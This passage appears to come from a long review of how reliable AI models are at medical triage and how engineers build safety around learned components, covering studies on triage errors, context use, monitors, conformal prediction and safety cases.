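In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked, but the other nine never did. Some participants also asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be "related to stress," which invited narrow answers.

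The larger loss came later, after a model had named a relevant condition. Models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7 percent were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident."

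The models also misread the situation. One told a participant to call an incomplete American phone number and then, in the same conversation, recommended Australia's emergency number. Two others focused on a single term in the message that was not central to the scenario, "pre-eclampsia" in one case and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In the most dangerous example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

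Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. The researchers scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a score above 80 percent corresponded to a success rate below 20 percent among participants. When GPT-4o played the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

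The study took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions or rank their suggestions more clearly. But more medical knowledge would not have closed the gap in naming conditions, because the models could already name a relevant one about 95 percent of the time. A more serious limitation is that participants were acting out someone else's illness. A person in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully, or might panic and describe them worse.

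### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that, among other things, advises people how soon to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

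ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, a 52 percent failure rate that was widely reported. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses.

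In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well," but gave more weight to the fact that he could still speak in full sentences.

Some of the added circumstances changed the model's advice. When two levels of care were both acceptable, adding a reassuring friend or relative raised the share of recommendations that shifted from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, though nearly all of these stayed within the acceptable range. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. Its results are compatible with errors being anywhere from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common among Black patients than white patients.

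The strangest result concerned a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, and in none when it also included normal blood test results. Blood test results have no bearing on whether a suicidal person needs help. A separate filter may control the banner, in which case the fault is in the filter, not the language model.

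### The same cases with other models and formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the plain version of each case, without the added relatives or obstacles. They also rewrote the cases in a patient's words, without adding or removing facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or in ordinary prose:

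| Wording and answer format | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original prompt, all six models sent both ketoacidosis cases to the emergency department every time. Their only errors in emergencies were on the asthma case without test results. ChatGPT Health had been wrong on one of the four plain emergency cases.

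The 50 percent figure for prose is largely a result of how the answers were scored. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical answer told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The two language models used as judges often scored this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours," because that was the nearest level to the main recommendation. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and disagreed with the benchmark's answer that the asthma case required the emergency department.

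This is good evidence that the original headline does not describe current models in general, but it may still apply to ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test. The safety of the conditional advice depends on whether the patient checks the glucose and acts on the result, and Bean's participants often failed to use correct suggestions. Answer format can also shift recommendations in either direction. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in 0 of 25 answers by letter and in 25 of 25 in prose.

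A newer comparison, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, found large differences between models. ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. ChatGPT-5.5's 8 percent error rate is clearly lower than the headline figure for ChatGPT Health, though the cases were different, and it is still high for people who may be struggling to breathe.

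### When specialists, students and nurses are the comparison

Performance also depends on the specialty. In *MentalHospital* (2026), 12 language models interviewed simulated psychiatric patients. Medical trainees beat Baichuan-M2, the strongest of the medical models, by an average of 27 percentage points on five objective measures, and experts beat it by 37. The best models did at least as well as experts on expressed empathy, diagnostic rigor and choice of treatment. They were worse at interviewing, which requires a clinician to work out what to ask next.

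In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, a hospital physician in San Francisco, argues that human clinicians are still better at real-world triage. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* gives some evidence against this. It reports that ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians' triage level for 76.1 percent of about 1,500 children in an emergency department, compared with 53.1 percent for nurses and 47.0 percent for Grok 3. Accuracy was measured against the physicians' judgment, not what later happened to the children, but the gap between ChatGPT and the nurses is too large to dismiss.

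People with medical training can also do much better with a model than without one. In a randomized trial with 68 medical students, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model named the correct diagnosis in 77.5 percent of cases, against 32.4 percent for those without one. For a rare disease that inflames blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero.

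The students' training may explain why they benefited and Bean's participants didn't. A medical student knows which symptoms to type in and can judge whether a suggested disease fits. The cases may matter too, because Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that are easy to look up, while the students faced diseases that few of them would have recognized.

### Ignoring context and misusing it

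Suppose a patient with severe kidney disease asks a model with access to their records about back pain. The model ignores the context if it recommends ibuprofen without accounting for the kidney disease, and misuses the context if it mentions the disease but claims that a half dose would therefore be safe. Both answers could harm the patient, but making the diagnosis more prominent in the records would help only with the first error.

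Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from material supplied with a question. It has 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of documents, and health care is one of 18 subject areas. Experts invented the material, altered existing facts or chose obscure sources, so that a model could not rely on its training data. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1 percent of the tasks.

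With the documents, ten models solved an average of 17.2 percent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best at 23.7 percent, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 at 21.1 percent. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks, so the scores don't mean that models fail to use most of what they read.

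The breakdown of the failures is more useful:

| Model | Failures with context ignored | Failures with context misused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 66.3% | 63.0% |

The two columns add up to more than 100 percent because one answer can contain both errors, as at least 17 percent of GPT-5.1's failures did. Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the others. If this pattern holds, later models will overlook fewer facts in a patient's record but may still draw the wrong conclusion from the facts they use, as ChatGPT Health did with the asthma patient's carbon dioxide.

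In one task based on documents about delivery drone software, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to bypass the safety checks with a nonexistent command. The model correctly refused, but the alternative it wrote left out the required request for airspace clearance, even though its explanation mentioned the related error code.

Most of the models tested on CL-bench date from late 2025, and newer versions did not always do better. GPT-5.2 solved 18.1 percent of tasks, fewer than GPT-5.1. Having GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points.

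### Retrieving records and guidelines

A common remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, software searches a collection such as the patient's records or treatment guidelines, and adds the most relevant passages to the question. This can supply facts the patient forgot to mention, or a guideline that changed after the model's training.

Retrieval succeeds only if the search finds the right fact and the model uses it correctly. If the search succeeds 90 percent of the time and the model uses what it finds correctly 70 percent of the time, the system gets 63 percent of the cases that depend on retrieval right. A perfect search would raise that to 70 percent, while perfect use of the results would raise it to 90. CL-bench suggests that developers should not assume a model will use the facts it is given correctly.

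Command R+, which could search the web, mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two models in Bean's study, but its users did no better in the end. A web search cannot reveal symptoms that the patient has not described.

Information about the individual patient seems more valuable. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, adding examination findings and test results raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 54.6 to 77.9 percent, mainly because it stopped sending people with minor illnesses to a doctor. The added data made no clear difference to the errors in emergencies, and in the suicidal patient's case the crisis banner no longer appeared when these data were included. *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* similarly reports that fuller, structured information about low back pain generally helped both models, but they still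 missed too many of the dangerous causes to work as independent triage tools.

Hospitals would also have to tell a model what their records mean. The best recent evidence comes from outside medicine. *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents that answer questions from databases. With GPT-5.6 Sol, over 60 percent of the remaining failures involved misreading the task, choosing the wrong data or confusing one item with another, much like the problem with the "temp" column. When the agent studied 12 sample questions and wrote itself a short guide to the databases, the guide raised its accuracy on new questions by 19 percentage points. A much longer guide that detailed the databases' structure slightly reduced accuracy. A hospital might therefore gain more from giving the model a few pages on how its staff record things than from giving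 it every document it has.

### Asking for the missing fact

A model can also respond with a question before it gives advice. Suppose that 100 people with type 1 diabetes report thirst and nausea, and that 30 of them have ketoacidosis. Sending everyone to the emergency department would cause 70 unnecessary visits, while sending nobody would miss 30 emergencies. Suppose also that a ketone reading would be high in 28 of the 30 and in 7 of the other 70. If the model first requests a reading and sends only the people with high ones, it misses 2 emergencies and causes 7 unnecessary visits. People without a ketone meter would still need default advice, and the safe default is to go to the emergency department.

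Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 37 percent of current models' prose answers asked the patient at least one question, and 60 percent made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Gemini 3 Flash asked a question in 52 percent of its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 in 17 percent. The test ended after one answer, so the researchers could not tell whether the questions led to better advice. They consider a test with scripted patient replies the most important missing experiment in this field.

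Older triage tools ask a planned series of questions, so users do not have to guess what matters. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* cites an Australian health system in which virtual triage redirected more than half of the users who had intended to visit an emergency department, reportedly safely. It also cites a Portuguese insurer where the figure was 48 percent. So people will answer such questions and may change their plans, but redirecting them is good only if they did not need emergency care.

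Instructions can also help. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to consider separately how serious a condition might be and how soon someone must see the patient, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0 percent and GPT-5.4 reached 88.3 percent. These were the highest scores in the study, though each comes from a single run.

Better evidence would have to come from people who are actually ill. Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026), in *Symptom checkers*, argue that studies using written cases or patients already at a clinic cannot establish how accurate such tools are at home. They want researchers to recruit people in advance and have them record their symptoms and the care they use.

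### Handing over to a clinician

Bedi and colleagues conclude that for now clinicians should make the decisions, with models only supporting them. A clinician can examine the patient and overrule a model's bad advice, but may also accept it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions about skin conditions with help from a model that cited its sources. The physicians did not know in advance that some of its answers or citations were wrong. As the title indicates, they became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

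Reading a model's reasoning may not protect users. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning by removing parts of it. ChatGPT 5's accuracy fell only from 92 to 90 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 86 to 78. As with the driving models, a sensible explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. A doctor would do better to check the advice against the patient and the guideline.

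A chatbot used without a clinician present needs some way to trigger the handover. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a chatbot that a patient foundation offered to people with Parkinson's disease. Experts reviewed the conversations that software had flagged and confirmed few of them as critical. But when one person wrote an explicitly suicidal message, the emergency protocol did not start. The foundation learned this only when it reviewed the conversations afterwards.

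A fixed rule, such as alerting a person whenever a message contains the word "suicide," would be more predictable than letting the model decide. But it would miss people who express the same thought in other words, such as the patient in one of Ramaswamy's cases who wished not to wake up.

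## Engineering a safe system around an unreliable component

A fixed rule that alerts a person when someone mentions suicide makes a chatbot service safer without improving the chatbot itself. Engineers likewise add backups for pumps and sensors because they expect parts to fail. In 2025, a committee of the National Academies argued that vehicles, robots and medical devices with learned components need similar protection. According to the committee, the rest of the system has to make up the difference between the failure rate that learning alone can achieve and the one-in-a-billion rate that safety engineers expect.

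The study, funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, covers physical systems, not chatbots, and surveys the technology only up to the end of 2024. The cutoff matters less than it might because much of the analysis concerns what engineers can check before a system goes into use, rather than how accurate any one model is.

### Training data as the specification

In ordinary engineering, one person writes down what each component must do, and another checks that it does. A learned component has no such document, and according to the National Academies, its training examples are its specification. Nobody can collect an example of every possible camera image combined with every possible laser reading, so the specification is always incomplete. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get a response between the two correct ones, but some learning algorithms don't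 reliably behave that way.

*Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* (Heyn, 2021) describes a sensor that learns to detect electric arcs in a switchboard so that a circuit breaker can cut the power. If the parts age, or an electrician installs the same sensor in a switchboard with different loads, the arcs change and the sensor may miss them. When the developers chose the training data, they fixed the context in which the sensor works, whether or not they wrote it down.

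The committee wants developers to plan what data they collect. They would list the scenarios a system will encounter, such as turning right across a crosswalk with parked vans nearby, and decide for each how much data to collect, how varied it must be and how accurate the component must be. Several teams could draw up these requirements independently and compare them. If someone had thought of it, a planned list might have included an icy street at four in the morning, which was missing from the umbrella model's training pictures.

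Collecting more data isn't enough to reach the target. Suppose ten times as much data halves a component's error rate. Getting from 3 percent to one in a billion would take about 25 halvings, or 10²⁵ times as much data. The committee therefore treats a component's accuracy as a compromise between the cost of data and the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the system.

### Monitoring the operating conditions

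In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), George Pappas, who chaired the committee, says that safety engineers restrict where a system may work until it is safe there, while machine-learning researchers want a model that works everywhere. A domain monitor enforces the restriction by checking whether the system is still inside its operational design domain and stopping it if it isn't.

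If a car is limited to freeways in daylight and good weather, satellite positioning can confirm that it is on a freeway, but it probably needs its cameras to detect fog. If a learned classifier interprets the images, the fog monitor will make mistakes too. Developers have to decide how sensitive to make it. In 100,000 minutes of driving, 1,000 of them foggy, a monitor might catch 99 percent of the foggy minutes and wrongly report fog in 2 percent of the clear ones. The car would then drive through 10 minutes of fog and stop needlessly in 1,980 clear minutes. A less sensitive setting might reduce the needless stops to 99 minutes but miss 100 minutes of fog.

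The monitor is likely to fail at the same time as the system it checks. Thin haze that the fog classifier misses may also hide a pedestrian from the same cameras. A humidity sensor or a live weather report would be a better check than a second network using the same images, even if it were less accurate on average, because its errors would have different causes.

### Objects the network has no way to notice

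A car can stay inside its domain and still meet something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of scooter. The committee therefore wants every learned component to have a novelty detector. A common design compares the network's internal numbers for a new input, written φ(*x*), with those for the training examples, and raises an alarm if even the nearest example is far away:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \min_i \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(x_i) \rVert$$

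The weakness is in φ, the network's representation of its input, because training only encourages a network to represent differences that help with its task. For example, if a pharmacy machine learns to sort pills by shape and every training pill is white, its network may ignore color. If it does, a red pill with the same shape as a familiar white one has the same φ and a novelty score of 0, so the machine drops it in the wrong bottle without raising an alarm.

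Training on pills of many colors would fix this fault, and training on huge, varied image collections should fix many others, but the committee points out that nothing guarantees the data will vary in every way that matters. Tests have the same limit. Developers can hold back some kinds of object from training and count how many the detector flags, but they already know about those kinds. They have to assume that future novelties will resemble them, and nobody can check that before the system is in use.

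After an alarm correctly flags a new object, someone has to identify it, collect examples, retrain the network and test it again, a process the committee calls an "outer loop." Waymo's repeated attempts to correct its cars' behavior around school buses suggest that this can take a long time, even for a familiar vehicle.

### Acting on uncertainty

The committee thinks a system that relies on learned perception should expect uncertainty and respond to it, whereas traditional safety engineering tries to remove it. A car that cannot identify an object 100 meters ahead should slow down and look again as it gets closer. At night it could turn up its headlights, and it should leave plenty of room for anything unfamiliar that might move. It could also check its planned path against written rules, or ask a remote worker for help, as Waymo's cars do.

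This would have been a good policy in Tempe, where the changing labels were a sign of uncertainty several seconds before the crash. But the policy depends on the component's output showing that uncertainty. A closer look helps when the first view was blurred or partly blocked, though it may not help when the network's training data included no such object, because sharper images can lead to the same mistake with high confidence.

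If a component is wrong 3 percent of the time and flags 90 percent of its errors as doubtful, caution can prevent harm from the flagged errors, but 0.3 percent of its answers will still be both wrong and confident. To reduce confident errors to one in a billion answers, it would have to flag all but one in 30 million of its errors. Other safeguards have to provide most of that reduction.

### Conformal prediction

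Conformal prediction is one way to decide when a component should abstain. It turns a network's scores into a set of possible labels with a stated error rate. In an example from the National Academies, the sets contain the true label 99 percent of the time.

Suppose that developers set aside 999 labeled street images that played no part in training. For each image *x_i* with correct label *y_i*, they compute a score from the probability *p̂* that the network gave to the correct label:

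$$s_i = 1 - \hat{p}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A high score means that the network found the right answer unlikely. The developers sort the scores and choose a tolerated miss rate *α*, here 0.01. The threshold *q* is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), which is 1,000 × 0.99, or the 990th smallest. For a new image, the set contains every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \le q \,\}$$

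If *q* is 0.95, the set includes every label to which the network gives at least a 5 percent probability:

| Label | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 97% | 62% |
| Cyclist | 2% | 30% |
| Signpost | 1% | 8% |
| Prediction set | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, cyclist, signpost |

The car can treat the first object as a pedestrian. It should abstain from labelling the second and slow down, because the object could be a signpost or a pedestrian, and a pedestrian may move.

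The guarantee is

$$P\big(y_{\text{new}} \in C(x_{\text{new}})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The proof assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, so its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In 990 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the true label. The proof works for a bad network as well as a good one, but a bad network will produce large sets and make the car slow down constantly.

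The guarantee is an average over all images, including those on which the car abstains, so the error rate can be higher on the images where it acts. If 800 of 1,000 images produce a single label, all ten expected misses could fall among those 800, and the car would be wrong on 1.25 percent of the images it acted on.

The average can also hide a dangerous condition. Suppose that 95 percent of the calibration images show daytime streets, where the set contains the true label 99.9 percent of the time, and 5 percent show streets at night, where it does so only 82 percent of the time. Overall,

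$$0.95 \times 0.999 + 0.05 \times 0.82 \approx 0.99$$

Now the company moves the car to a service that does half its driving at night. The figure becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.999 + 0.5 \times 0.82 \approx 0.91$$

The miss rate has risen from 1 percent to 9 percent, although the network and the threshold are the same and neither kind of street looks different. The proof no longer applies because a new image is now more likely to be a night image, which tends to rank near the top. An object that isn't on the list of labels is a worse problem, because no set can contain the right answer.

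Separate thresholds for day and night would help, provided the car selects the right one. Developers can also recalibrate after release. The committee notes that a car can detect within seconds where a pedestrian went, so it could keep adjusting its predictions of movement as it drives. A hospital may wait days for a diagnosis to check a prediction against. In both settings, recalibration comes too late for the first people affected by the errors.

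The method also needs a very large calibration set to reach extremely low error rates. The position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) has to exist in a list of *n* scores, so *n* must be at least 1/*α* − 1. A miss rate of one in a billion therefore requires at least 999,999,999 calibration images. With fewer, the prediction set would always have to include every label. The committee's remark that calibration needs comparatively little data is reasonable for 99 percent coverage, but not for targets like this.

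### The arithmetic of rare failures

Developers would need less testing if they could prove mathematically that a network behaves well, but they still rely on testing because the methods of proof are too limited. The committee reports that the best methods have been tried on collections of small images, such as handwritten digits, and would have to scale up by orders of magnitude to handle the networks that cars use. They also mostly cover slight changes to individual pixels rather than the larger changes that snow causes.

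If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 3/*n* bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that reads 1,000 scans without an error could therefore still have an error rate of 0.3 percent.

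NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026) puts American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. At that rate, the distance a fleet must cover without a death to show that it is no worse is slightly under 300 million miles:

$$\frac{3}{1.10 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 273 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in October 2025, and at that pace, driving that far would take about two years and seven months. The required distance also grows as the death rate falls. Potter reports in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* that the rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, which raises the distance to 294 million miles.

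The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have a 5 percent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, and a fleet five times safer would have about a 55 percent chance. A single death during the test would raise the required distance to about 431 million miles. These figures hold only if the software stays the same and the test miles represent the roads where the cars will later drive.

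Showing that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of operation without a failure. A fleet of 3,000 cars running day and night would need 114 years to do this. Human drivers fall far short of that standard. At an average of 30 mph, the 2025 death rate works out to about 330 deaths per billion hours. A self-driving car could therefore be far safer than a human driver and still fail the test that engineers apply to aircraft controls, so a regulator has to say whether it is comparing the car with human drivers or with aircraft controls.

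### Arguing from several kinds of evidence

Since no single test is enough to show that a system is safe, developers have to combine different kinds of evidence. They can do this in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. The developer must give evidence for every claim, explain why the evidence supports it, and keep the case up to date.

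A robotaxi company that claims its cars will wait for stopped school buses would have to support at least three smaller claims: that the cars recognize the signals, that they keep waiting while the signals are active, and that a remote worker's wrong answer cannot send them past the bus. Test drives might support the first and simulations of whole encounters the second. A reviewer would then see that neither supports the third. Similarly, a hospital could use a silent trial to support a claim about false alarms, but not a claim that the alarms save lives.

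Uber's test program shows how useful a written safety argument could have been. The program's safety in Tempe rested on the claim that an operator would take over in an emergency. Anyone who had to document that claim would have needed proof that operators were watching the road, and the company's own camera footage contained evidence that some weren't. But a company can base a tidy argument on a false assumption, so much depends on who reviews it and how hard they try to find the flaw.

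Two international standards deal more directly with unforeseen situations. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous even though no part has broken. Heyn's paper explains that learned components need this because an object recognizer that achieves its promised accuracy has met its requirement even if it sometimes misses a person. Developers following the standard reduce the risk from known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones, for example through varied road tests and simulation. They then have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards after release.

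ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for requirements on the training data, an argument that the component is safe enough, and monitoring once it is in use. Neither standard can list the unforeseen situations, so both call for evidence of a serious search for them. RCR Wireless News' *CES 2026* (2026) says ISO/PAS 8800 is clear about outcomes but vague about methods. The article promotes a testing tool meant to fill that gap, but its criticism is consistent with the National Academies' finding that the field still needs new standards and testing methods.

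### Thirteen people try to define the context

All these safeguards assume that someone has described the conditions in which the system should work. For *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) asked 13 people in the car industry how they describe these conditions. Seven worked for companies that supply carmakers and four for carmakers, and the other two came from a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration.

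None of the engineers was entirely sure what a "context definition" meant for automated driving. Two thought it was the same as the operational design domain, but most saw the domain as a simplified version of the context. They also worked in different orders. One started with what the car should do, studied where that would happen and derived the domain from it. Another started with a narrow domain, worked out what the car could do there and then adjusted each to fit the other.

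Interviewees said that nobody had settled what "good weather conditions" means, which makes it hard to compare one team's description with another's. "Dry freeways in daylight" is also unclear, because it could include or exclude driving through an unlit tunnel at noon, or past a construction zone that has narrowed the freeway to one lane. An engineer who labels training images and an engineer who designs the domain monitor could interpret these cases differently without discovering that they disagree.

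The interviewees also reported that people often fail to record their assumptions as assumptions. A developer might assume that some measured quantity changes linearly, and a colleague might later take this for a fact. The people who write the software often have no part in defining the context, and there is no accepted way to show that a domain description is complete. As a result, developers are overly cautious, starting with a very narrow domain and extending it in small steps. This takes more time and money, but it is better to err on the side of caution.

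The study is small, and most of the interviews took place at one supplier. It also predates both ISO standards, so practice may have improved. But its most important finding doesn't depend on the standards. Reviewers cannot challenge unwritten assumptions, and a safety case built on them will look more complete than it is.

### Responses in 2026

*Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026), a policy paper from the Washington think tank New Lines Institute, contains the most ambitious proposal to build on the committee's work. Carchidi accepts the diagnosis but doubts that machine learning alone can meet safety-critical standards. He asks the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on neuro-symbolic systems for safety-critical uses, with a further $80 million to $100 million for a research institute devoted to one application.

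The committee had called more broadly for a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering. Its caution about any single technology seems wiser. As the work on driving rules showed, explicit logic can rule out known contradictions, but it still depends on learned perception to detect pedestrians. Carchidi also defines reliability as accuracy plus consistency, where consistency means that the same input always produces the same output. Consistency makes a system easier to test, but an X-ray network that relies on a metal token can give the same wrong answer about a patient every time.

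Carchidi makes a stronger case that companies have left their customers to work around the limits of models that nobody tested thoroughly before release. The new measures of safety requested in the paper would be useful whichever technology succeeds.

The study may not have become a reference point in the wider debate about AI. In September 2026, *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) highlighted the institution's reports on cybersecurity, biotechnology and the future of work, but not this one. A short list of highlights is weak evidence of neglect, and the engineers the committee wanted to reach may read the study anyway. Its message would also make poor publicity, since the National Academies say outright that they are not urging the public to broadly trust safety-critical systems with learned components.
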